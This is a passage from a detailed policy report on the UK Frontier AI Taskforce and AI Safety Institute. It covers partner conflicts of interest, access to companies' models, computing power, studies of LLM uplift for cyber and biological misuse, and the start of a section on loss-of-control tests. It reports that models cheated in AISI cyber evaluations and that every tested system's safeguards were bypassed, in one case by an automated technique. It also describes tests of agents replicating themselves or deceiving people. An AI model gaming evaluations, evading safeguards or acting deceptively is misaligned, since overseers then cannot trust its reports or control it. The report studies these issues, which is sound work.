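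Such a system would have been valuable to AISI for longer than a demonstration, but building it and persuading companies to use it would have taken a long time. Hogarth announced the partnership two days before the summit and described the infrastructure as work in progress, so OpenMined's contribution at that point is best regarded as a plan.

### Whether the partners were independent

In September the Frontier AI Taskforce justified its existence by arguing that a "neutral third party" had to develop evaluations, because otherwise AI companies might be "marking their own homework". But some of the people and organisations it relied on had worked closely with those companies.

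ARC Evals had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. Heidy Khlaaf, who was to lead the work at Trail of Bits, had previously worked at OpenAI, where she led the safety evaluation of Codex, a model that writes computer code. Paul Christiano, the former OpenAI researcher on the taskforce's advisory board, had co-founded the organisation that housed ARC Evals. Hogarth had invested in Anthropic and agreed to sell his stake.

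Past employment is probably the least serious of these ties. Khlaaf no longer worked for OpenAI, and someone who has seen how a developer tests its own model may be harder to mislead than an outsider. ARC Evals had more reason to stay on good terms with the companies, because an evaluator needs the developer's permission to test a model before its release. An evaluator that hopes to test the next model has an incentive to avoid a public dispute over the current one.

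If the government adopted ARC Evals' approach, it would be giving companies tests they already knew and had accepted. Even if everyone acted in good faith and the tests were good, they would be less likely to catch a danger that both the companies and ARC Evals had overlooked.

Christiano's position was awkward because he advised a body that had chosen his organisation as a partner. IBTimes UK's *Britain's AI task force aims to tackle cybersecurity threats* reported that board members had joined in an individual capacity. The passage is confusingly worded, but it seems to mean that they would stay out of procurement deals involving their own organisations. If so, Christiano should have had no say in any agreement with ARC Evals. He could still influence which risks the taskforce studied, and Hogarth presumably wanted him on the board for his views on that subject.

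A partner could be independent of the AI companies without being neutral. ARC Evals, Apollo and the Center for AI Safety all existed to study severe risks from AI, and their staff probably believed the risks were real. Advai sold testing, so it stood to gain if governments decided that AI systems needed more testing. Carruthers wrote that the partnership gave "validation" to the company's technology, and its chief executive, David Sully, hoped for "an enduring relationship" with the taskforce. For a summit session meant to raise awareness of danger, these incentives to find risks may have mattered more than any temptation to be lenient with OpenAI.

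In response to concerns about conflicts of interest, the government said that DSIT's normal rules applied. Munby told the Lords committee this when it asked about Hogarth. People who left would also have to follow the business appointment rules, which govern the outside jobs officials may take after leaving.

These rules were written for individuals who hold appointments, not for organisations under contract. They cover matters such as a chair's shares or a researcher's next employer. DSIT may have set separate conditions for its contractors. The award form for Trail of Bits has no entry on conflicts of interest, though the specification it refers to could have contained one. Neither Munby's answer nor Hogarth's reports covered what a partner had to disclose about its work for AI companies, or whether such work could exclude it from testing a particular company's model.

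The rules left some doubts even about individuals. Matt Clifford, the vice-chair of the 2023 advisory board, later took a job at Anthropic while chairing the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public research funder. He resigned as its chair on 7 September 2026 after an MP raised a concern about a conflict of interest, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* notes that nobody has alleged he acted improperly. The case shows how small the group of people is that moves among the companies, funders and government bodies in this field.

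That scarcity is also the best defence of the taskforce's choices. If hardly anyone else had the necessary skills, rejecting partners with company ties would often have meant running no test. Officials came close to making this argument when they wrote that Trail of Bits and Faculty were each the only firm that could supply the services they wanted. But those statements are weak evidence, because DSIT had to make them to use the exception from competition, and a single tender is to be expected when a department approaches only one firm.

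The defence is strongest for ARC Evals. In 2023 nobody could gain experience of testing unreleased frontier models without a developer's permission, so anyone with that experience necessarily had a tie to a developer. The defence is weaker for cybersecurity, where many companies had relevant skills, although probably few had someone with Khlaaf's knowledge of both security and language models. DSIT published too little about Faculty's work for anyone to judge how well the defence applies there.

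The taskforce was probably right to use these partners for the summit. Its demonstrations did not decide whether a company could release a model, so OpenAI or Anthropic had little to gain from a lenient result. The partners' ties to these companies would matter more once AISI tested new models before release and told ministers whether they were dangerous. For that work, AISI needed either its own staff to run the tests or clear rules about which partners could examine which company's models.

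## Access to company models and to computing power

AISI could test a company's model only as far as the company allowed, even with its own staff and clear rules for its partners. No British law in 2023 required developers to show their models to the government. The taskforce also needed computers, and the number depended on the access it obtained. Sending questions to a model on the company's servers takes hardly any hardware, but running a large model independently, retraining it or studying its inner workings takes a great deal.

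### What each level of access allows

| Access | What the tester gets | What the tester can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Public use | The product that customers use, with its normal safeguards | What help an ordinary user can get |
| Higher limits | The same model, with more requests and permission to send harmful ones | How the model does on thousands of questions, and how well its safeguards survive long attacks |
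| Fine-tuning | The ability to train the model further | What a skilled user could get the model to do with extra training |
| No safeguards | A version that rarely refuses, with the company's filters switched off | What the model knows and can do |
| Unreleased models | A version that the public does not yet have | Whether there is a danger that the developer could still fix before release |
| Weights | The numbers that make up the trained model, to run on the tester's own machines | How the model works internally, and how it does on questions the company must not see |

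How early officials get access to a model is separate from how much of it they can examine. A company might let them try a model three weeks before its launch, but only through the interface that customers will later use. Officials would have time to act on a warning but could more easily miss a danger. If the company instead shared the weights of a model that had been on sale for a year, they would be less likely to miss a danger but would find it only after the public had been using the model.

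Fine-tuning matters because a model's first answers can make it look weaker than it is. DSIT called this the "evaluation-capability gap" and listed it among the problems that AISI might study. Hogarth told the Communications and Digital Committee in September 2023 that assessing a model's risk to cybersecurity took people who could fine-tune it and extend its abilities in that area. They can't fine-tune a model if the company only lets them type questions. Safeguards cause a similar problem, because when a model refuses a question about a virus, the tester can't tell whether it could have answered.

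Access to a model's weights gives testers the most freedom and lets officials keep sensitive test questions from the company. This secrecy matters most in national security, where DSIT argued that only governments could run evaluations. Hogarth raised a similar issue with the Lords, asking whether the government should pass taxpayers' data through a system run by Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, or use one it controlled.

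Even access to a model's weights does not reveal what data it was trained on. Hogarth pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI knew what data the company had used to train GPT-4, then its best model. Without the training data, a tester may mistake a memorised answer for a real ability. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* adds that, without this data, it is very hard to judge whether a model has unforeseen or dangerous capabilities, or whether its developer could have done more to prevent them early in training.

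### From a pledge to a negotiation

Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May 2023 (UK government, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI*, 2023). Less than three weeks later, he announced that the three companies would "give early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes" (Sunak, *PM London Tech Week speech*, 2023). The word "or" let the companies offer only priority access, which could mean no more than better service on a model already on sale. A week after the speech, it was still unclear what kind of data the companies had pledged to share, according to The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023).

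In the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report, published on 7 September, Hogarth wrote that the companies had "already committed to giving us deep model access", so that his researchers would not be constrained in their evaluations. He attributed this commitment to the Prime Minister's announcement, but Sunak had spoken only of early or priority access.

Three weeks later the government was still negotiating with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other firms to examine the internal operations of their language models, according to Bloomberg Law's *UK Seeks Greater Access to AI Companies' Technology* (2023), a summary of a Financial Times report based on unnamed sources. The developers were reluctant because access could reveal proprietary information or make them targets for cyberattacks. If the talks succeeded, AI companies would be showing a government the inner workings of their technology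 for the first time, according to Information Age's *UK government calls for AI infrastructure access ahead of global summit*.

The companies' worries were reasonable. At the September hearing, Ben Brooks, head of public policy at the AI company Stability AI, put the cost of training and developing GPT-4 at about $100 million. Anyone who stole the weights would get the result of that spending for free, and a new government unit would have been one more place to steal them from. These worries mainly concern weights and inner workings, so they are weaker reasons for refusing to let officials question an unreleased model that stays on the company's own servers.

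On 30 October Hogarth described the June commitment as one to "early and deeper access" and wrote that the Frontier AI Taskforce had since been working with the companies "to secure this world first model access". Three days later, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology again used the phrase "priority access" and said it would "seek" the same access for AISI, whose research and evaluations would depend on it.

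DSIT's wording on 2 November may have been a formality, since the companies had made their promise to the taskforce and officials had to ask them to extend it to the taskforce's successor. The October wording is harder to dismiss, because Hogarth wanted to show progress and would have had good reason to announce it if a company had opened an unreleased model to his team. He may have had partial access that he could not discuss, but more probably the companies had not yet given the taskforce most of what he had described in September.

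Neither Hogarth nor DSIT named a model that the taskforce had used before the summit. Without any special agreement, its researchers could pay to use GPT-4 or download models whose developers had published the weights. Brooks told the Lords that the most powerful downloadable model, funded by the government of Abu Dhabi and released the week before, rivalled GPT-3.5, one of the models behind ChatGPT. His own company had fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 within days of its release.

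The taskforce could study models somewhat behind the frontier in depth, but the best ones only superficially. ARC Evals had access to unreleased models, but that access did not automatically extend to the British government. Public models were probably enough for a set of ten-minute demonstrations, because a danger in a public product illustrates the risk at least as well as one in a secret prototype. They were not enough for AISI's main job. Hogarth expected a handful of companies to finish training much more capable models in the first half of 2024, and AISI could warn ministers about those models before release only if the companies gave it access.

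### The testing agreement of 2 November

On the second day of the summit, governments and companies agreed to work together on testing the next generation of models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the European Union and ten countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China had signed the summit's general declaration on AI safety the day before but is not on this list. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google and Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Hogarth later counted nine companies, presumably treating the two Google names as one.

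The participants agreed that testing should happen before and after a model's release and should cover harmful capabilities, especially those affecting national security, public safety and society. Governments planned to invest in their own testing capacity, share results with other countries where it was safe, and develop common standards in due course. AISI's first milestone was to build an evaluation process in time for the models due in 2024.

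Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) called the agreement non-binding. Sunak said governments would probably need "binding requirements" eventually, but that it was better for now to move quickly without laws, according to Bracknell News' *AI Safety Institute will make UK global hub, Rishi Sunak says*.

The official texts differ on how much the companies had promised. In the joint statement, the companies recognised the importance of collaborating on tests. The *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), which the UK government issued on its own authority, went further. It reported that the companies had agreed to "support the next iteration of their models to undergo appropriate independent evaluation and testing", and it welcomed commitments from companies to let AISI test their models before release.

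Sunak went further still in his closing speech, saying the deal included monitoring models during training, according to City A.M.'s *No more marking own homework on AI says Sunak*. But his officials had listed testing early in training runs among "more ambitious policies" for future summits. The list also included putting voluntary commitments on a legal footing and requiring developers in some circumstances to prove that a model was safe before releasing it. Sunak therefore presented as agreed something that participants had only discussed.

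The agreement left most practical questions open. The participants did not set a minimum period for testing before a launch, specify the level of access, or decide what would happen if a government found something dangerous. AISI could not have stopped a release in any case, since DSIT had stated that the institute would not be responsible for release decisions.

The agreement was also vague about which government should do the testing. The joint statement gave governments a role in seeing that outside evaluators tested models "developed within their countries". Governments remained responsible for protecting their citizens from models released in their countries, but a company could easily read the text as giving the main role to its home government. Most of the companies on the list were American, although Google DeepMind had its headquarters in London, and the United States was setting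 up its own safety institute.

Some governments were more enthusiastic than others. In the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, warned that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability". The German government said only that it was "interestedly taking notice" of AISI's foundation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he looked forward to "partnering closely" with AISI, so his company's conduct over the following months was a fair test of the agreement.

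### Whether the companies gave early access

Hogarth announced on 5 February 2024 that AISI had started testing models from leading AI companies before release, but he did not name the models or the companies. That month the Financial Times reported that AISI had access to Gemini Ultra, a Google model that was not yet public, according to The Verge's *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*.

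The same Financial Times report showed that the two sides were still arguing over questions they had left open at Bletchley. The companies wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if AISI found a fault, as China Daily relayed. People close to the companies also pointed out that they had no legal duty to change or delay a product because of AISI's tests, and urged the institute to work faster. The request for speed was reasonable, because a two-month test is of little use to a company that finishes its model three weeks before launch.

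In April, Politico reported that the promise was failing. According to a summary in a newsletter by the Center for AI Safety, one of the taskforce's partners, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared their models with AISI before release, and only Google DeepMind had. Anthropic had by then released Claude 3, which the Center described in the newsletter as the most powerful language model available to the public.

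The companies' replies to Politico confirmed two weaknesses in the agreement. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called testing before release "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies having to satisfy a different tester in every country, and said that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. His concern about duplication was reasonable, but if every American company had taken that view, AISI would have had early access to hardly any models except Google DeepMind's.

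The government gave its account in May, in the AI Safety Institute's *Our fourth progress report* (2024). Hogarth wrote that AISI had tested "a frontier model before it was deployed", as the Chancellor had announced in the Budget, and that the leading companies had shown "real engagement". In February he had written of "models" in the plural. Testing only one model would be consistent with both the report about Gemini Ultra and Politico's claim that only Google DeepMind had given access. But Politico could have missed other cases, because companies tend to keep unreleased models secret and may ask testers to do the same. AISI's first published technical results, also from May, came from models already available to the public, so they are not evidence of early access.

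Access improved soon afterwards. In June 2024 Anthropic announced that AISI had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. In August, as *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government* in Communications of the ACM reported, the two companies signed memorandums giving the American institute access to new models before and after release. This also helped Britain, because the American and British institutes had agreed that spring to work together on testing.

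The UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart published their first joint report on a pre-release test on 19 November 2024. It covered an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in October. A second report, on OpenAI's o1, followed on 18 December. According to Hersey (2024), in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*, AISI had by then tested 16 models in a year, including one from OpenAI. Officials told Hersey that legislation would make it easier to work with more companies.

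It therefore took more than a year after the June 2023 pledge before all three companies were publicly known to have given AISI early access. This makes the pledge weak evidence of what the government could test in October 2023. The delay doesn't prove that the companies broke their word, since Sunak had set no deadline and "priority access" was vague.

AISI still depended on the companies' consent in 2026. In January an MP noted that Google DeepMind had let AISI test Gemini 3 before its release, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Kanishka Narayan, a DSIT minister, replied that the government gave no "running commentary" on which models it could test, because of commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Outsiders therefore cannot check whether a company is keeping its promise unless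 AISI or the company publishes something.

The United States also relied on voluntary access, but on somewhat clearer terms. Its testing body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had agreements with five companies and received versions of models with weaker safeguards to test, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Under a newer framework, developers could hand over a model for up to 30 days before release, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). Officials reportedly wanted versions close to launch, which makes tests more realistic but leaves developers less time to fix problems.

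The security problem that held up the talks in 2023 also remains. The Secure Access to Frontier AI Taskforce, a Google-sponsored project at the British defence think tank RUSI, is working on guidance for giving outsiders access safely. Its members include people from Faculty and METR (formerly ARC Evals), both partners of the 2023 taskforce.

### Computing power

Hogarth wanted his researchers to have the same resources they would have at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI. In September 2023 he wrote that the taskforce was working closely with No 10 Data Science, the data team in the Prime Minister's office, to give the researchers the computing power they needed "to hit the ground running". He intended it for fine-tuning models and for interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. He did not say how many machines they would get, or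 what type.

The taskforce could have done useful work with modest computing power. Fine-tuning a small open model takes a few graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation in AI. The largest open models need many more, and experiments on their inner workings can take more still, because researchers may have to run the same model many times and record what happens at each step. A data team in Downing Street probably could not match the computing power of a leading AI company, but the taskforce did not need to train its own frontier model.

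The government's larger plan was Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol that the taskforce had supported. It was announced in September 2023 as part of a national AI Research Resource. Hogarth wrote in October that Isambard-AI would have thousands of GPUs and be among the most powerful supercomputers in Europe "when built". He also claimed that these steps "fundamentally change the kind of projects researchers can take on inside the Taskforce", which was premature for Isambard-AI because it had not yet been built. On 2 November, DSIT promised AISI priority access to the Research Resource.

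Isambard-AI could not have contributed to any work before the summit. Its first phase, with 168 GPUs, was running by mid-2024, and the full machine, with more than 5,000, opened in July 2025. Brooks had warned the Lords about this kind of delay in September 2023, when he called the government's supercomputing plans promising but "a multi-year problem" and asked for investment that researchers could use immediately.

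If the Bristol supercomputer had opened earlier, it would have helped the taskforce mainly with open models. The taskforce could not have run GPT-4 on it in October 2023 unless OpenAI had shared the weights, so tests of the most advanced systems depended more on the companies' consent than on computing power.

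## Research on misuse in cyber-attacks and biology

Most of the taskforce's misuse research before the summit did not need unreleased models. The AI Safety Institute (AISI) summarised this work in February 2024, and its conclusion on cyber-attacks concerned "currently deployed" LLMs. The summary drew four conclusions: LLMs might make novices more capable of doing harm; they might coach novices in ways that web search could not; people could easily get past the models' safeguards; and future models would probably be much more capable in the same fields. AISI wrote that quantitative evidence supported all four, but nearly all the figures it published concern the last one and come from a test with 101 microbiology questions.

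### Expert scores for the stages of a cyber-attack

Security specialists at Trail of Bits divided a cyber-attack into stages and each stage into tasks, such as discovering a vulnerability or getting stolen data out of a network. They then scored an LLM on each task by comparing how well it did with how well an expert would do. They concluded that there "may be a limited number of tasks" in which an LLM could make a novice more capable or faster.

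Dividing the attack into tasks was sensible, because an attacker has to complete every stage. Suppose an attack has five stages and a novice has a 50% chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all five is about 3%. If an LLM guarantees success at one stage but doesn't help with the others, the chance rises only to about 6%. An LLM can therefore give real help with a few tasks and still leave most novices unable to carry out an attack.

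AISI did not publish the number of tasks, the scores or the name of the model. In its one example, researchers asked an LLM to invent a user for a simulated social network, and it produced a very convincing persona that someone could multiply into thousands with little effort. This is a reason to worry about disinformation, but it provides little evidence about whether a novice could break into a computer.

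AISI acknowledged that the study's main weakness was its reliance on the judgement of cyber experts, with no baseline of people working without an LLM. The study therefore did not measure uplift, because an answer that experts score at 60% of their own standard could be far better than what a novice would find with a search engine, or no better. Experts can also spot and correct errors in an answer that a novice may follow for days.

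### What measuring uplift would have taken

In a proper test, researchers randomly assign people with little experience of the task to two groups. Both groups can use the web, and one can also use an LLM. They get the same tasks, equipment and time. For a cyber study, the tasks could be those Trail of Bits had listed, set up on an isolated network. Assessors then decide who succeeded without knowing who was in which group.

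Uplift is the difference between the success rates of the LLM group and the web group. If 20% of the LLM group and 10% of the web group succeed, the uplift is 10 percentage points, or a ratio of 2. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use an LLM may be more skilled, or more desperate, than those who don't. The control group needs web access because a real attacker without an LLM would still have it.

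A study comparing people with and without LLMs needs many participants. With 20 in each group, success rates of 10% and 20% would mean two successes against four, a difference that could easily be luck. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) expected success rates of about 19% without LLMs and 40% with them, and calculated that they needed about 75 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting that difference. The tasks also have to be the right difficulty. If almost everyone fails with or without an LLM, the study will miss cases where the LLM helped people complete most of a task.

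The taskforce could hardly have run a study like this before the summit. Trail of Bits' three contracts covered only 12 weeks. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, warns that such studies are hard to do well and can take months to plan and run. Expert scoring was a reasonable substitute given the deadline, and it could at least show which tasks deserved a proper trial.

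Even if uplift had been measured, that would not have shown how large the risk was. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues that evaluators should combine capability tests with an analysis of how attackers operate and what damage they could do. It cites past cases in which researchers intensively studied a capability that never became a practical threat.

### The comparison with web search

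For its second conclusion, AISI compared LLMs with web search. In many cases the two gave users broadly the same level of information, though LLMs were sometimes faster. The researchers found that, for some uses, an LLM could coach people and help them solve specific problems, which might give an uplift over search. They also found that LLMs were often wrong and might leave a novice worse off.

These findings suggest opposite effects. Unlike a web page written for a general reader, an LLM can respond to a description of what has just gone wrong. This help is most valuable to someone who is stuck, but that person will also find it hard to notice a mistake in the answer. The net effect could be positive for one task and negative for another, and only a trial with real users can show which. AISI did not say how its researchers made the comparison, how many questions they asked or whether any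 novices took part. The result is best treated as a plausible observation about what LLMs offered in 2023.

AISI also did not say who carried out this comparison with web search. It credited Trail of Bits for the cyber study, Faculty for the work on safeguards and its own staff for the microbiology questions. Its account of the misuse research does not mention Gryphon Scientific or RAND, the two partners with assignments in biology. Either could have made the comparison, since Gryphon's task was to identify how LLMs might speed up the life sciences and RAND was comparing LLMs with the internet in its own study. But AISI did not attribute any particular finding to Gryphon. It described its work with the partners it named as joint, so the result from the microbiology questions is the only misuse result clearly produced by government researchers alone.

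The work with Faculty showed that people with fairly little skill could get past the safeguards of the LLMs tested, sometimes immediately and sometimes within a few hours. The safeguards also sometimes failed to respond to harmful requests even when no one tried to get past them.

### RAND's study of biological attack planning

RAND ran the best-designed misuse study of any of the taskforce's partners in 2023. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, asked whether LLMs helped people to plan a biological attack more than the internet alone did. RAND published its method in October 2023, shortly before the summit, and the final results in January 2024.

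Mouton and colleagues recruited 12 teams of three people to play non-state attackers, and assigned three teams to each of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two unnamed LLMs, labelled A and B. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, with up to 80 hours of work per member. The researchers added three teams to one scenario to see how much people's background mattered. Two of these teams had operational experience but knew little about biology or LLMs. The third was very experienced with LLMs but not with biology or operations.

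Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans on a scale from 1 to 9. Each plan received one score for biological feasibility and another for operational feasibility. Mouton and colleagues multiplied the two scores and took the square root to get a viability score. A plan that scores 3 and 3 gets 3, while one that scores 5 and 1 gets 2.2, although both average 3. The lower result makes sense because an attack fails if either half of the plan fails. The experts scored the plans separately, discussed the reasons for the lowest and highest scores, and then scored the plans again.

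| Teams | Access | Average viability score |
|---|---|---|
| Four main teams | Internet only | 3.52 |
| Four main teams | Internet and LLM A | 3.64 |
| Four main teams | Internet and LLM B | 2.96 |
| Two teams with little knowledge of biology or LLMs | Internet and one LLM | 1.69 |
| One team of experienced LLM users | Internet and LLM B | 5.24 |

The main teams with an LLM scored 0.22 points lower on average than those without one. The p-value was 0.64, so a gap at least this large would appear about 64% of the time if LLMs made no difference. The experts rated none of the 15 plans satisfactory.

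With only 12 main teams, the study could detect only a difference of about one point or more. Mouton and colleagues estimated that confirming a difference of 0.22 points would take a sample ten times as large. A rough calculation from their figures gives a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with an LLM to 0.8 points better. The results are therefore good evidence against a large benefit under these conditions, but the study could have missed a modest one.

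Differences between people seem to have mattered more than access to an LLM. The team of experienced LLM users got the highest score, apparently, judging by the chat logs, mainly by reading the academic literature carefully. Its score should also be adjusted downwards, because only four experts assessed its plan and they skipped the group discussion, which had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. Half of the eight experts worked for RAND or Gryphon, which had supplied the team members. This is not ideal, though it gave them no obvious reason to favour one kind of access over another.

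LLM A refused so many detailed questions that its users often went back to Google, so its score reflects the product's safeguards as well as the model's knowledge. The taskforce's work with Faculty suggests that a determined attacker might have got more help from it. But refusals probably don't explain the whole result, because LLM B refused less often and its teams did slightly worse, partly because they had to spend time checking its answers. Mouton and colleagues did not test models without safeguards or models fine-tuned for the purpose.

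Mouton and colleagues also tested only planning, and carrying out a biological attack is harder still. Of 209,706 terrorist attacks in a database covering about 50 years, only 36 used a biological weapon, and the median number of deaths in those 36 was zero. When RAND announced the results, it concluded that LLMs "do not increase the risk" of such an attack. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought this might overstate the findings, since the study covered only planning. The announcement did overstate them, but in the study itself Mouton and colleagues wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

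The taskforce probably had no part in this research. RAND paid for it from gifts and its own operating income, and AI companies gave RAND access to the models. Mouton and colleagues thanked many people and organisations, but not the taskforce or DSIT, and mentioned the taskforce only in a note citing its first progress report. Their teams were already querying the models by 16 August, three weeks before Hogarth announced that he was engaging with RAND.

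The taskforce did, however, have ties to the people behind the study. Hogarth had named Mouton and Jeff Alstott as the leaders of the RAND team he wanted to work with, and Alstott oversaw the research programme that included the study. Gryphon supplied 18 of the 45 team members and helped to design the exercise. Its contract with the taskforce began on 21 September, while at least some of the teams were still at work. Officials may therefore have heard about the findings early. The study shows that the taskforce had chosen partners who knew how to measure uplift, but not that the taskforce could do so itself.

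### How the cyber findings have aged

AISI soon stopped relying only on expert judgement. In tests published in May 2024, it gave models 95 public "capture the flag" problems, 83 written for high-school students and 12 for university students. A model solves a problem by finding a piece of text hidden in a file or on a server, so nobody has to judge how good its answer is. These tests measure what a model can do by itself, but still do not measure how much it helps a novice.

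Later results suggest that Trail of Bits' 2023 conclusion was about right at the time. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), models in late 2023 completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks, which need less than a year of experience. By late 2025 the best models completed 50% of them on average. In 2025 AISI also tested the first model that could complete an expert-level task, the kind that usually takes a person more than ten years to learn.

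Progress then sped up. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete, measured by how long they would take a human expert, was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Two models released after that, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted. Both completed a full simulated attack on a company network, although the network had no active defences, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The Decoder also reports that a newer version of Mythos has since completed all of AISI's attack simulations.

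These numbers may misstate what the models can do. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which could make them look more capable than they are. It had also found that the usual limits on computing power in such tests could make them look less capable. The simulated networks are also easier targets than a company whose security team is watching for intruders.

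The idea that LLMs help novices with only a limited number of tasks is out of date. In 2023 a novice had to understand the model's advice and act on it, and could fail at any stage where the advice was poor. An agent that completes a whole simulated attack removes most of that work. AISI's tests still do not measure uplift, since no novices take part, but for attacks on poorly defended networks it is now almost certainly large for anyone who can use such a model without its safeguards. Others may soon have similar help, since AISI found in 2026 that two leading models with public weights performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier.

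### How the biology findings have aged

Whether RAND's result still holds depends on whether the work is written or done in a laboratory. LLMs now clearly help novices with written work. AISI asked non-experts to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus, and those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible version compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Because this is a ratio of odds, the difference in success rates depends on how many of the internet group succeeded. If 10% of them had written feasible instructions, about 34% of the LLM group would have done so. If 50% had, the figure would be about 82%. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a similar advantage on computer-based tasks, where novices with LLMs outperformed the internet-only group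 and even experts.

RAND's tasks also required the teams to plan an operation, so results on these tasks do not show that RAND was wrong about the models of summer 2023. But RAND's study is not evidence that current models give no help with planning. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), by other researchers at RAND, argues that models can already guide motivated users towards developing biological weapons.

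The evidence from physical laboratories is much weaker. In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices eight weeks to work through five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Of these, 77 could use LLMs and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. The LLMs came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions were off. The participants received only safety training, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

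Only four people in the LLM group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The LLM group had a higher success rate at growing cells (69% against 55%), but the difference was just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks, they estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so LLMs may also have made success slightly less likely. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

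As in RAND's exercise, the work was so hard that nearly everyone failed. If LLMs had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The LLM group did get further on average, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. This suggests that LLMs gave some help that the final success rates do not capture. The participants were novices with a few hours of training in how to use LLMs, so the results provide little evidence about what a trained biologist could do with the same models.

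The trial's results were consistent with the taskforce's earlier observations about coaching and errors. Participants could get useful step-by-step guidance from the models for growing cells, but the models often gave wrong answers on a task that involved choosing the right DNA fragments. The LLM group sent its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to ask for the correct ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

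LLMs have also become better coaches since the trial's designers chose their models. In December 2025, AISI reported that every frontier model it tested was better than human experts at answering questions about failed experiments. It also reported that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with an LLM, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. But it did not publish success rates or say how novices without an LLM had done. Without that comparison, AISI's observation is not evidence of uplift, because more determined people may also use the model more. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, heavier use of LLMs did not predict success at growing cells.

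The finding that safeguards could easily be bypassed needs more qualification now than it did in 2023. By late 2025 AISI had found ways past the safeguards of every system it had tested, but the effort required varied widely. An expert needed about 10 minutes to bypass one leading system's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another system released six months later. Some systems could still be bypassed with basic attacks, and safeguards in other fields were often weaker than in biology. The best-defended systems are therefore no longer easy to bypass, at least for someone who has to find a new weakness by hand. In February 2026, however, AISI announced an automated technique that could defeat even those systems, so the hours of expert work may not deter an attacker who obtains a similar tool.

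## Demonstrations of AI agents acting against instructions or deceiving people

At Bletchley, the taskforce presented work on loss of control as well as its research on people using LLMs to do harm. Loss of control means that an AI agent does something harmful that its users did not ask for and may not notice. To be dangerous in this way, an agent would need to be able to carry out a long task by itself and have some tendency to break rules or mislead people. ARC Evals had tested the ability and Apollo Research the tendency. All the results on loss of control that the AI Safety Institute cited in February 2024 came from outside partners.

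### ARC Evals' tests of what agents could do

ARC Evals investigated how close existing models were to autonomous replication and adaptation, in which an agent copies itself and sustains itself without human help. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) did not require an agent to be able to steal its own weights from its developer, because someone else might leak or steal them.

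The researchers built four agents, three from versions of GPT-4 and one from Anthropic's Claude. Each agent worked in a loop. The model wrote some reasoning and then an action, such as a computer command. The scaffold carried out the action and added the result to the text the model would see next. A person watched each run and checked any action that could affect the outside world.

Each agent tried 12 tasks once, which made 48 runs.

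| Task | Agents that completed it, out of four |
|---|---|
| Find a password in a computer's files | 4 |
| Make a phone call through an online service | 2 |
| Look up a vote count on Wikipedia | 2 |
| List the ten most-read BBC articles | 1 |
| Eight harder tasks | 0 |

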